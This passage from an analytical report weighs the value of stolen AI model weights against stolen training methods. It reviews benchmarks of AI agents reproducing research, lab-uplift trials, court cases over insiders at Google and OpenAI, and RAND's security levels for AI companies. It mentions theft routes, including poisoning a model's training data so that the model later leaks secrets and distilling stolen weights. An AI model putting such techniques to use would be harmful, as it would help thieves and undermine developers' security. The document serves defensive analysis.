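The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that two years of OpenAI's ordinary research may have produced results all at once, just when the company had solved its problems with large pretraining runs and had spare computing power. If that's right, the jump won't continue at the same pace. Averaged over the whole four years, the loss fell roughly twice as fast as it did before 2026, not seven times as fast. We can't tell from the figures from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham whether the change is lasting or the result of a backlog, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

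Pretraining loss also misses reasoning almost completely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Anyone who used pretraining loss to value OpenAI's secrets in 2024 would have put almost no value on the method behind o1. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, publishes his company's curve and likewise stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

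Even a moderate speed-up would make an insider who stayed and kept reporting, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos, more valuable compared with one who left and brought what they remembered. A particular technique would lose its value in fewer months, so a researcher who left last spring would have less to offer a new employer. Each month of a company's lead would also be worth more. At the eight-month rate, seeing the leading company's work 2.5 months early is like having about 25% more computing power. If the pace doubled, it would be like having over 50% more.

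### A stolen model or a stolen method

In the example of the leader and its rival, stealing the methods saved the rival eight months. Stealing the weights would save it the full 35 months, provided it had enough chips to run the model. A rival with few chips should therefore prefer the weights, and so should anyone who wants to use a powerful model but not build one.

A rival that trains its own models faces a harder choice between stealing weights and stealing methods, because weights become outdated while a good method can serve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. OpenAI showed its reasoning work publicly less than a year after it first had something to hide, and DeepSeek published its own version a few months later. A rival that stole the method in late 2023 would have had it about a year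 before DeepSeek published, but would have benefited only if it had the chips, data and engineers to use it.

A thief with the weights can also distil the stolen model, using it as a teacher to train a student model. Nobody can close the thief's account or limit the number of questions, and the thief can compare teacher and student more directly than from the text of their answers alone. The stolen model would therefore help the thief train a successor, even if the thief never learned how the leader had made the original.

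Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's weights were of little use to China without the training recipe. He worried most about the theft of a later model that could do AI research itself, because the thief could use thousands of copies as specialists to work on the missing recipe.

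## Controlled tests: can an AI model stand in for the specialist?

Aschenbrenner's worry depends on a large AI model's ability to teach people to use machines like itself, which no captured engine could do. If its stones fell short, a trebuchet could not tell the Avars why, and a gun could not tell the smiths of Tanegashima how to close its breech. Someone running an AI model can paste in an error message, ask what went wrong, and ask again if the answer doesn't work. An AI agent can also write the corrected program and run it, so the model may replace the pupil as well as the teacher for work done on a computer.

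A stolen model can't help with its own setup until it is running. But the thief can get help from a different model, since good ones are free to download and can run on a private computer, where the conversation won't be reported. A bigger limitation is that a model doesn't normally contain a record of how its developer made it. Unless the developer included its own code and internal documents in the training data, the model would have to rediscover the training recipe or rebuild it from notes that the thief had also stolen.

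### Rebuilding research from a paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could rebuild research from a written account. They gave agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference and told them to reproduce the results from scratch, without looking at the original code. The researchers developed a detailed marking scheme for each paper with one of its authors. An AI judge marked the agents' work against these schemes, which contained 8,316 items in all.

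The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2 per cent, but reached 24.4 per cent when the researchers changed its instructions and stopped it from finishing early. They also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, while o1 averaged 26.6 per cent. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it hardly improved after that, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

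Those scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3, at 63.5 per cent. That is far above the human figure, which covers only three of the 20 papers. The listing doesn't make clear whether Kimi K2.5 took the full test or a simplified version that marks the code without running it, on which o1 scored 43.4 per cent. Because the original code for almost all the papers is online, newer models may have been trained on it. Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) describes a successor, PaperBench+, with harder, original tasks.

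Even a perfect score on PaperBench would not prove that a stolen document is enough to reproduce the work. Papers leave things out, so Starace and colleagues gave each agent a list of clarifications from the paper's original authors. Collins's laser builders had to get that kind of information by telephone, and a thief would have no author to ask. PaperBench therefore tests how well an agent can use explicit knowledge after somebody has filled in the worst gaps.

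### How detailed a leak has to be

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent gains from different kinds of description. They used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on one server with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

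Zhao and colleagues turned 19 of the contestants' improvements into tasks. In each, the agent started with the program behind one record and tried to match the next record. It had to work either with no help or with one or more of three hints: pseudocode, which is an outline close to real code; a description in ordinary language; or a short paper. Its score was the share of the human speed-up that it recovered:

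(*old record* − *agent's time*) ÷ (*old record* − *new record*)

If the old record was ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that took nine minutes scored 50 per cent. The human contestants scored 100 per cent by definition.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, reaching about 40 per cent with the pseudocode and 46 per cent with all three hints. With only the description or the short paper, it never got above 26 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code.

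All four models in the study came out in early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model could do in late 2026. The differences between the hints are more interesting. A leaked outline of the code would have helped these agents much more than a leaked explanation of the idea, and a remark overheard at a party would presumably have helped less than either. Good engineers need less detail, so these differences should shrink as models improve.

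In the main test, o3-mini started each time from the human record. Zhao and colleagues also had it build on its own earlier attempts, and it recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. A company's training recipe contains a long series of such improvements, so an agent that got each one slightly wrong could lose most of the benefit of a stolen recipe.

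The contest model has 124 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many. PaperBench is also small in scale, since each agent had a single graphics chip. Neither test involves keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks, which Wang thought a thief would not know how to do.

### Choosing what to try next

In both tests, the agent tries to reach a result that somebody else has already achieved. A thief who wanted to improve on a stolen recipe would also have to decide which experiments were worth running.

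The evidence on this is weaker, and some of it comes from biology. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, runs a set of tests called AstaBench. When Ai2 first published results, its best agent scored about 53 per cent overall. Agents did reasonably well at searching the literature and running code, but struggled to turn a research idea into working code.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent was given the evidence the laboratory had at the time and asked to choose the next step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 49 per cent. The criteria also reward agreement with the laboratory's own decision, and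 a good biologist from another laboratory might sometimes have disagreed with it.

The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well and then chose the wrong next one. One-sentence hints from the researchers showed that the agents already knew the necessary biology but lacked a sense of which fact mattered most at that moment.

### Novices in the laboratory

AI agents can write code, but they can't do physical lab work. Laboratory trials with beginners are the best available test of whether a model's advice can replace a teacher for physical tasks.

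*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

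Only four people with AI completed the trial's main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). There had been good reason to expect the models to help. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post (2026) by someone who helped run the trial.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the help could have more than doubled a novice's chances,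 or reduced them.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text does, as Polanyi would have expected. But one task turned out to be fairly easy, although the organisers had thought it would be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the participants without AI managed it.

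That result supports an argument in SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Its author, a former research biologist, thinks scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, and so overrate tacit knowledge. The weapon designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed may have made the same mistake.

Many of the failures also had little to do with hand skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with planning on a computer. Only 29 of the 77 participants produced a workable plan, and the models had often given bad advice. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. But most participants with a workable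 plan still failed, and the 29 were probably more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily raise everyone to their success rate.

The British government's AI Security Institute has found larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet. A plan is explicit knowledge, so AI could help a lot with planning but only a little with physical work. But the institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, which is harder to reconcile with Active Site's result. Different tasks or models may explain the discrepancy.

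GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects outside them. Experienced scientists also seem to find AI more helpful for thinking than for hands-on work. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

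The bad advice in these trials is their most relevant result for model theft. Training a model takes very little manual skill once the chips are in place, but a thief who knows little about training may be no better than a biology novice at noticing when a model's suggestion is wrong.

### Models at work in the companies

Some AI companies already use their models for research. When GPT-6 Astra launched, Wang and Fanelli's publication Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki considered the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Latent Space's writers, who had tried it before release, counted it among the first "fully capable AI Engineers".

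OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two later models, includes tests of whether they could help improve AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" on this measure and rated its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, lower.

Pachocki had a product to promote, so his remark deserves some caution. The High rating is more convincing because it is a warning about risk. But an intern at OpenAI works with the company's code and records of past experiments, alongside people who can set sensible tasks and spot bad results. A thief with only the model's weights would lack all of that support.

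A thief who had also stolen the company's messages and code history might recover some of what the supervisor knows. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers had a model describe the unstated knowledge that expert tutors use when students make mistakes, then gave the descriptions to novice tutors as guidance. Tutoring of this kind happens in conversation, so a transcript captures most of it. Much of the work of training a model also leaves a written record, in code, logs and arguments between colleagues. The method would not have helped anyone learn a physical skill such as hauling on a trebuchet's ropes.

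### Who still needs a Bousas

A thief with a strong AI model probably doesn't need one of the developer's specialists to run stolen weights. The model can help a competent engineer with unfamiliar serving software, though a very unusual design might still take longer. A specialist is probably also unnecessary for rebuilding a well-documented method on a small scale, because an agent can test its own code within minutes and correct many of its mistakes without a teacher.

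A large training run is different because feedback is slow and expensive. If a model recommends a bad setting, the thief may find out only after using weeks of computing time. None of these experiments shows how often that would happen. A direct test would give some ordinary programmers a large cluster and a strong model, give others only the cluster, and compare the results. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this kind, which tested AI help with hacking tasks and had 157 participants. But a realistic version for model training would be very expensive, and publishing the results might help thieves. Until someone runs such a trial, it seems safest to assume that people who have managed large training runs are still worth recruiting, especially for a rival with plenty of chips and little experience.

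Strong models may also change what a rival needs from such a person. The Avars needed Bousas to teach them how to build a whole machine. A rival with good AI agents may need only a few facts that the agents can't easily work out, such as which of five promising methods failed at full scale. In LabBench, a single sentence sometimes made up for what an agent lacked. If that is also true of AI research, better models will reduce a rival's need to hire an insider but make the insider's casual remarks more valuable.

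## Case reports: what insiders at AI companies have taken

At least four disputes over insiders at AI companies had reached American courts by December 2026. One concerns an attempt to record the kind of conversation that a rival with good AI agents might want to overhear. Only one dispute has ended in a verdict. In the others, nearly everything the public knows about the insider's conduct comes from prosecutors or a company that filed suit, and has not been tested at trial.

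### Google's data centres

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains its models. His job gave him access to internal documents about Google's own AI chips, the Nvidia chips it also used, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. He copied text from the documents into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded the notes to a personal account. The government says he transferred 1,255 documents in all, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

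He was looking for work in China at the time. The Wire China, which reported on the trial, says a recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One rejected him because he lacked experience in chip research. Another worried that Google builds so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, and the uploads began the same month. Rongshu then offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while Google was still paying him. At a public event in Beijing that November, he told investors that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such large computing systems.

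Google nearly failed to catch Ding. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him. Ding, who was in China looking for investors, denied that he wanted another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later somebody told Google about the event in Beijing, and within days the case had gone to the FBI. Prosecutors also alleged that Ding had asked a former intern to scan his badge at the office while he was away, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

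In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft would benefit one. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Most of the prosecutors' evidence of Ding's dealings with state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, and Chhabria did not think it proved what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files months earlier.

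The theft convictions stand, though the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

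In October the American government imposed sanctions, without a trial, on Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes Ding as convicted of economic espionage, though the judge had acquitted him of that charge two months earlier.

### xAI and the people OpenAI hired

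In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before he left. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

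An employee can take files to a new job without the new employer asking for them, using them or knowing about them. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, three lawyers at the firm Fenwick, report that companies in many recent AI disputes accuse people of taking secrets in their last days at work, hiding what they did, and going straight to a competitor. They add that such secrets could save a competitor years of work and billions of dollars. They are writing for companies that might hire them, and they give no example of a competitor that saved either.

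### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

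The complaint against him alleges that cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI also said it had evidence of plans to place more recorders around the building.

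Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or espionage. At first they didn't allege a motive or say that any government had directed him (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). The recordings were encrypted, and nobody had said publicly whether investigators could decrypt them.

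The allegations have since grown. Prosecutors say that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), which also reports alleged contact with the Saudi royal family. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that by late November prosecutors were also alleging that he had photographed confidential files, uploaded files to Dropbox, and was affiliated with the Saudi government. The allegations about files don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's earlier statement, since a confidential file need not contain weights, code or customer data.

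A court first kept Alfozan in custody, then released him on bond in November. His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

### Device files and Apple

The fourth dispute is about hardware. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and several former Apple employees, alleging that they had taken confidential information to help OpenAI build devices. OpenAI denies it. In October OpenAI made a similar accusation against someone who had left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple.

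OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts on 2 June, his last day. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) mentions pictures of the device, manufacturing data, supplier information, and reports on how to coat and seal its parts. OpenAI also claims that he presented its plans to senior Apple managers.

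Apple says its own review found no evidence for any of this. Its lawyers argue that the phone numbers OpenAI identified don't match the one the employee used for work at Apple, and that they found no OpenAI files where he stored his work. Both companies are investigating themselves during a lawsuit, so neither account deserves much trust yet. No court has decided whether anyone misused the files.

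### Documents, code and talk

| Case | What the insider took or sought | For whom | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Documents on chips and data centres | His own startup; an earlier employer also possible | Guilty of seven thefts, acquitted of seven espionage counts; appeal under way |
| xAI's suits | Files on models, source code (alleged) | OpenAI, which denies it | Suit against OpenAI dismissed in February 2026, with leave to amend |
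| Alfozan, OpenAI | Conversation; later also confidential files (alleged) | Saudi government ties (alleged) | Nothing on guilt; released on bond |
| Former OpenAI employee | Files on an unreleased device (alleged) | Apple, which denies it | Nothing on the allegation |

No one in these cases has been publicly accused of taking a frontier model's weights. This is a little surprising, given how useful the weights would be to a thief. Companies may guard their weights better than their documents, or thieves may have taken weights without anyone finding out. Most of the accused were also changing jobs or starting a company. A new employer wants help building its own products, and a rival's weights would be hard to explain to colleagues.

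Ding's documents covered how to run thousands of chips together, the subject that the podcaster Shawn Wang thought a thief would find hardest. Some of that expertise had evidently been written down. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding whether any confidentiality rules applied to Google's internal library. Ding, who had already begun to copy the documents, replied that the rules applied to them, but not to knowledge once a person had left the job. His lawyers said that the copies were personal notes, meant to help him retain what he had learned at Google. If so, he took 4,374 screenshots because he didn't trust himself to remember a system he had worked on for years.

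Ding's prospective partners also wanted him to recruit people. Early in 2023, when Rongshu was planning to train a large language model, the chairman asked him which core people he could bring to the team. That April, he and Ding pitched the project to investors. Ding had by then uploaded most or all of the documents, but one firm still complained that the pitch omitted many technical points and asked for more detail on how he would build the system. Ding may have been withholding what he knew or may not have known enough.

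### Why anyone would record a meeting

Whoever hid the recorder at OpenAI presumably expected to hear things they couldn't read in a file. According to the complaint, meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. A meeting about research could give away an algorithmic insight, like the overheard phone call that worried RAND's experts. A foreign government might also want to know what OpenAI planned to release or was telling American officials, even if it didn't intend to train a model.

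A recorder also picks up news before anyone writes it down, and someone who knows nothing about AI can plug one in. The specialist in such a scheme listens to the recordings and identifies the remarks that matter.

But the device is weak evidence that conversations are worth more than weights or code. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that Alfozan worked on a product team. He may have had no access to weights. If the allegations are true, he may have recorded meetings because they were what he had access to. Nobody has said publicly that the recorder captured anything useful during its two days behind the television.

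### No capability that anyone can point to

None of the four cases has produced public proof that a recipient gained a capability. Prosecutors said Ding's documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer. But according to The Wire China, they offered no evidence that he sent the trade secrets to anybody, or that he opened the notes after uploading them. He did download the files to his own computer in December 2023. The closest thing to a transfer was a product video he shared with MiraclePlus. Prosecutors said the technology he explained in it was really built by Google.

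Orban cast his great gun in three months with bronze supplied by the sultan. Ding had far less support. Nineteen months after his first upload, he had two full-time employees and one part-time, and was still looking for money. A state-owned company in Shanghai had offered to invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the founder of MiraclePlus also invested. That would buy about three servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each at current prices. Ding was promising a platform for tens of thousands of chips, so he would have depended on partners such as the Shanghai company, which had also offered computing power.

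The FBI searched his house about six weeks after his presentation in Beijing, so we don't know what he would have built with another two years, or whether the documents would have saved a well-funded company time. The case suggests that the documents and an engineer who had worked with them were not enough to produce a quick result without chips and money.

### Pay, ambition and the state

Bousas taught the Avars because they were going to kill him. Nobody has publicly alleged any threat in the four AI cases. Ding answered a recruiter, accepted a salary and then decided he would do better with his own company. The xAI and Apple disputes are about people who moved between American employers. These cases resemble Orban and his two offers much more than Bousas at Appiaria.

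Ding also resembles A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands. A member of Ding's team made a similar comparison during their tour of Chinese investors, when he brought up the hardships of Qian Xuesen, an American-educated engineer who returned to China in the 1950s and helped develop its missiles. Ding laughed and asked him to drop the subject. In late 2023 Ding applied for a government talent scheme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. Anyone applying for government support has a reason to write that, so it is weak evidence of why he took the files.

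Chhabria's ruling depended on what Ding intended at the time of the theft, but the timing of intent matters less to a security team than to a court. An engineer who steals documents to advance his own career can offer them to a state a year later, with no earlier recruitment for anyone to detect. As The Next Web notes in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the material has left Google whichever law applies.

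If the allegations about Alfozan are right, his case would be closer to traditional spying. But "affiliated with the Saudi government" could describe a loyal volunteer, a paid agent or a man under pressure, and outsiders can't tell which until more evidence comes out. Coercion is the hardest motive to detect, because both the extortionist and the victim who gives in have strong reasons to keep it secret. The fact that these four cases include no known coercion therefore doesn't show that it is rare.

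### The people who get caught

These cases almost certainly overrepresent careless people. Ding advertised Google's technology on a stage. As a reference, he gave MiraclePlus an email address in the name of a Google vice-president, which prosecutors said he had set up himself. Even so, Google had closed its inquiry before the tip arrived. It might never have noticed an employee who had copied the same files and then quietly joined a Chinese company. Someone could find the OpenAI recorder behind a television, but an employee who memorized information would leave no device to find.

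Medieval chroniclers recorded mostly successes, but court records are biased toward failures, because an insider appears in them only after being caught, often before the recipient has had time to benefit. So the lack of any proven gain in these four cases is poor evidence that stolen AI secrets are useless. Most moves between companies, such as Meta's recruitment of rival researchers in 2025, don't lead to public accusations of theft, and outsiders don't know how many of them involved it.

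Whether a company goes public about a theft can also have little to do with how much it lost. A company that reports a theft admits that its security failed, and may have to discuss its secrets in court. One that is already fighting a rival, as OpenAI and Apple are, gains something by accusing it. Governments have their own motives for publicizing a case. The director of national intelligence used the announcement of Alfozan's arrest to argue for winning the race to superintelligence.

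Trials are also better at establishing what someone took than what it was worth. A jury in a trade secrets case has to decide whether the information was secret and had some value because it was secret, but not how much time it would save a rival. Prosecutors said Ding had undercut a decade of Google's work. He owes less than $190,000 in restitution, but that figure doesn't show how much the information would help a rival either, because restitution compensates a victim for its losses and Google still has its technology.

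Ding's lawyers pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took. The jury still accepted that the documents contained trade secrets. Such wide access also meant that a rival seeking those documents could have approached many other people.

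## Protective measures: expert judgement and the historical record

A 2024 RAND study deals with protecting model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights in a second RAND study in July 2026. The second study's central advice is that companies let fewer people open a document. Watching any one person does little good when 160,000 people can open it. Both studies rely heavily on expert judgement, because victims seldom publish what happened to them and nobody can run trials with real spies. But governments have tried many of the same measures on glassmakers, textile workers and physicists, and historians know roughly how some of those attempts turned out.

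### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 techniques for stealing weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND included a technique if someone had used it in a real attack or if enough experts vouched for it. It interviewed just over 30 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied these 38 to insights and added six more. Five of the six work because people can see, hear or remember an idea. A thief might read a screen over someone's shoulder, watch through a window, hide a microphone, draw an employee into conversation, or approach a former employee. In the sixth, the thief tampers with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

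The experts gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting secrets out of people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

This ranking comes from the study's twenty experts, of whom three specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Half of them attended a workshop in San Francisco, and the researchers also held eight interviews. Such a panel is better able to judge how a spy would approach an engineer than which secrets are worth guarding, or how much guarding them would harm research. The workshop took place in May 2025, fourteen months before publication, and AI agents did much less of the companies' work at that time. The study does mention that a coding assistant that can read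 everything may pass one team's secrets to another, a danger that has grown since the workshop.

### What the levels ask of staff

Both studies use a scale of five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the table lists only some of the measures that each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Added for staff around the weights | Added for staff who know insights |
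|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic security training | Very little |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Regular training and drills, strict rules on remote work | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with months and $1 million, or an insider | Monitoring of all use of the weights, approval by more than one person | Background screening, software that flags unusual behaviour, spot checks |
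| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Occasional integrity tests, a ban on unauthorised devices | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships, searches on leaving, review of publications |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, $1 billion and a state's resources | Supervision of everyone with physical access | No remote work, a single compartment each, possibly living on site |

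The scale covers insiders only from level 3. RAND warns that insiders remain one of the biggest risks at level 2, so a company can secure its model weights to level 2 and still have little protection against its own staff. Above level 3, the measures start to change how people live as well as how they work. In 2024 RAND thought no company could yet reach level 5 for weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

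Level 4 includes an old counter-intelligence technique in which the company gives each group a slightly different version of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting. If a version turns up elsewhere, the company knows which group leaked it. Soviet physicists did a great deal of checking because they feared planted designs, so even a rumour of such traps might slow a thief down. A company that uses them also has to make sure that its own engineers don't train a model on the wrong version.

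### One question, five companies

*Compartmentalisation* means dividing secrets so that no one person or system holds the whole. To show how it works, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who chooses data for another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data.

With no precautions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1 the chat is encrypted, but Chen and anyone who steals an employee's password can still open the other team's files. At level 2 she has to go through her manager, and the training team sends her only a summary of how the data affect the recipe, because she doesn't need the recipe itself.

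The later levels add controls to enforce that boundary. At level 3 the two teams have codenames and separate secrecy agreements, and the summary goes through a channel that records each transfer and raises an alarm at anything unusual. At level 4 two people must approve the transfer, each team's files have their own encryption keys, and Chen's copy has a hidden mark that identifies her. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it to her team's building on a storage device.

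Compartments force a thief to recruit somebody in each one, but they also stop Chen from asking a follow-up question. Whoever writes a summary, like Collins's laser builders, may not know which details matter to someone else. Compartments are therefore likely to block the unwritten knowledge that colleagues pass on by chatting, which hinders a spy but also harms the company.

### Where the experts disagreed

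The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about the higher levels for model weights, with opinions ranging from the belief that level 3 would stop anybody to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND's workaround is to let people use the weights through software that prevents them from copying the file, so researchers can still run experiments on the model.

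Experts also disagreed about capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some thought a cap would be very effective with little downside, while others thought it would fail and also get in the way of legitimate use. With a cap of one megabyte a second, for example, the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about eighteen days to leak. The same connection could carry answers to nearly 700 people at once, each receiving text at the fastest single-user speed that vLLM reported for that model. The cap would be useless for protecting an algorithmic insight, since two pages of text would get through in a hundredth of a second.

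Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money for protecting insights, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential against states. The recorder that led to the October 2026 arrest at OpenAI supports the intelligence side, though a routine search of the room would have found it without any soundproofing. The argument about productivity was more unusual, because both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that loss, which a panel of security experts can't settle.

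### Where the companies stand

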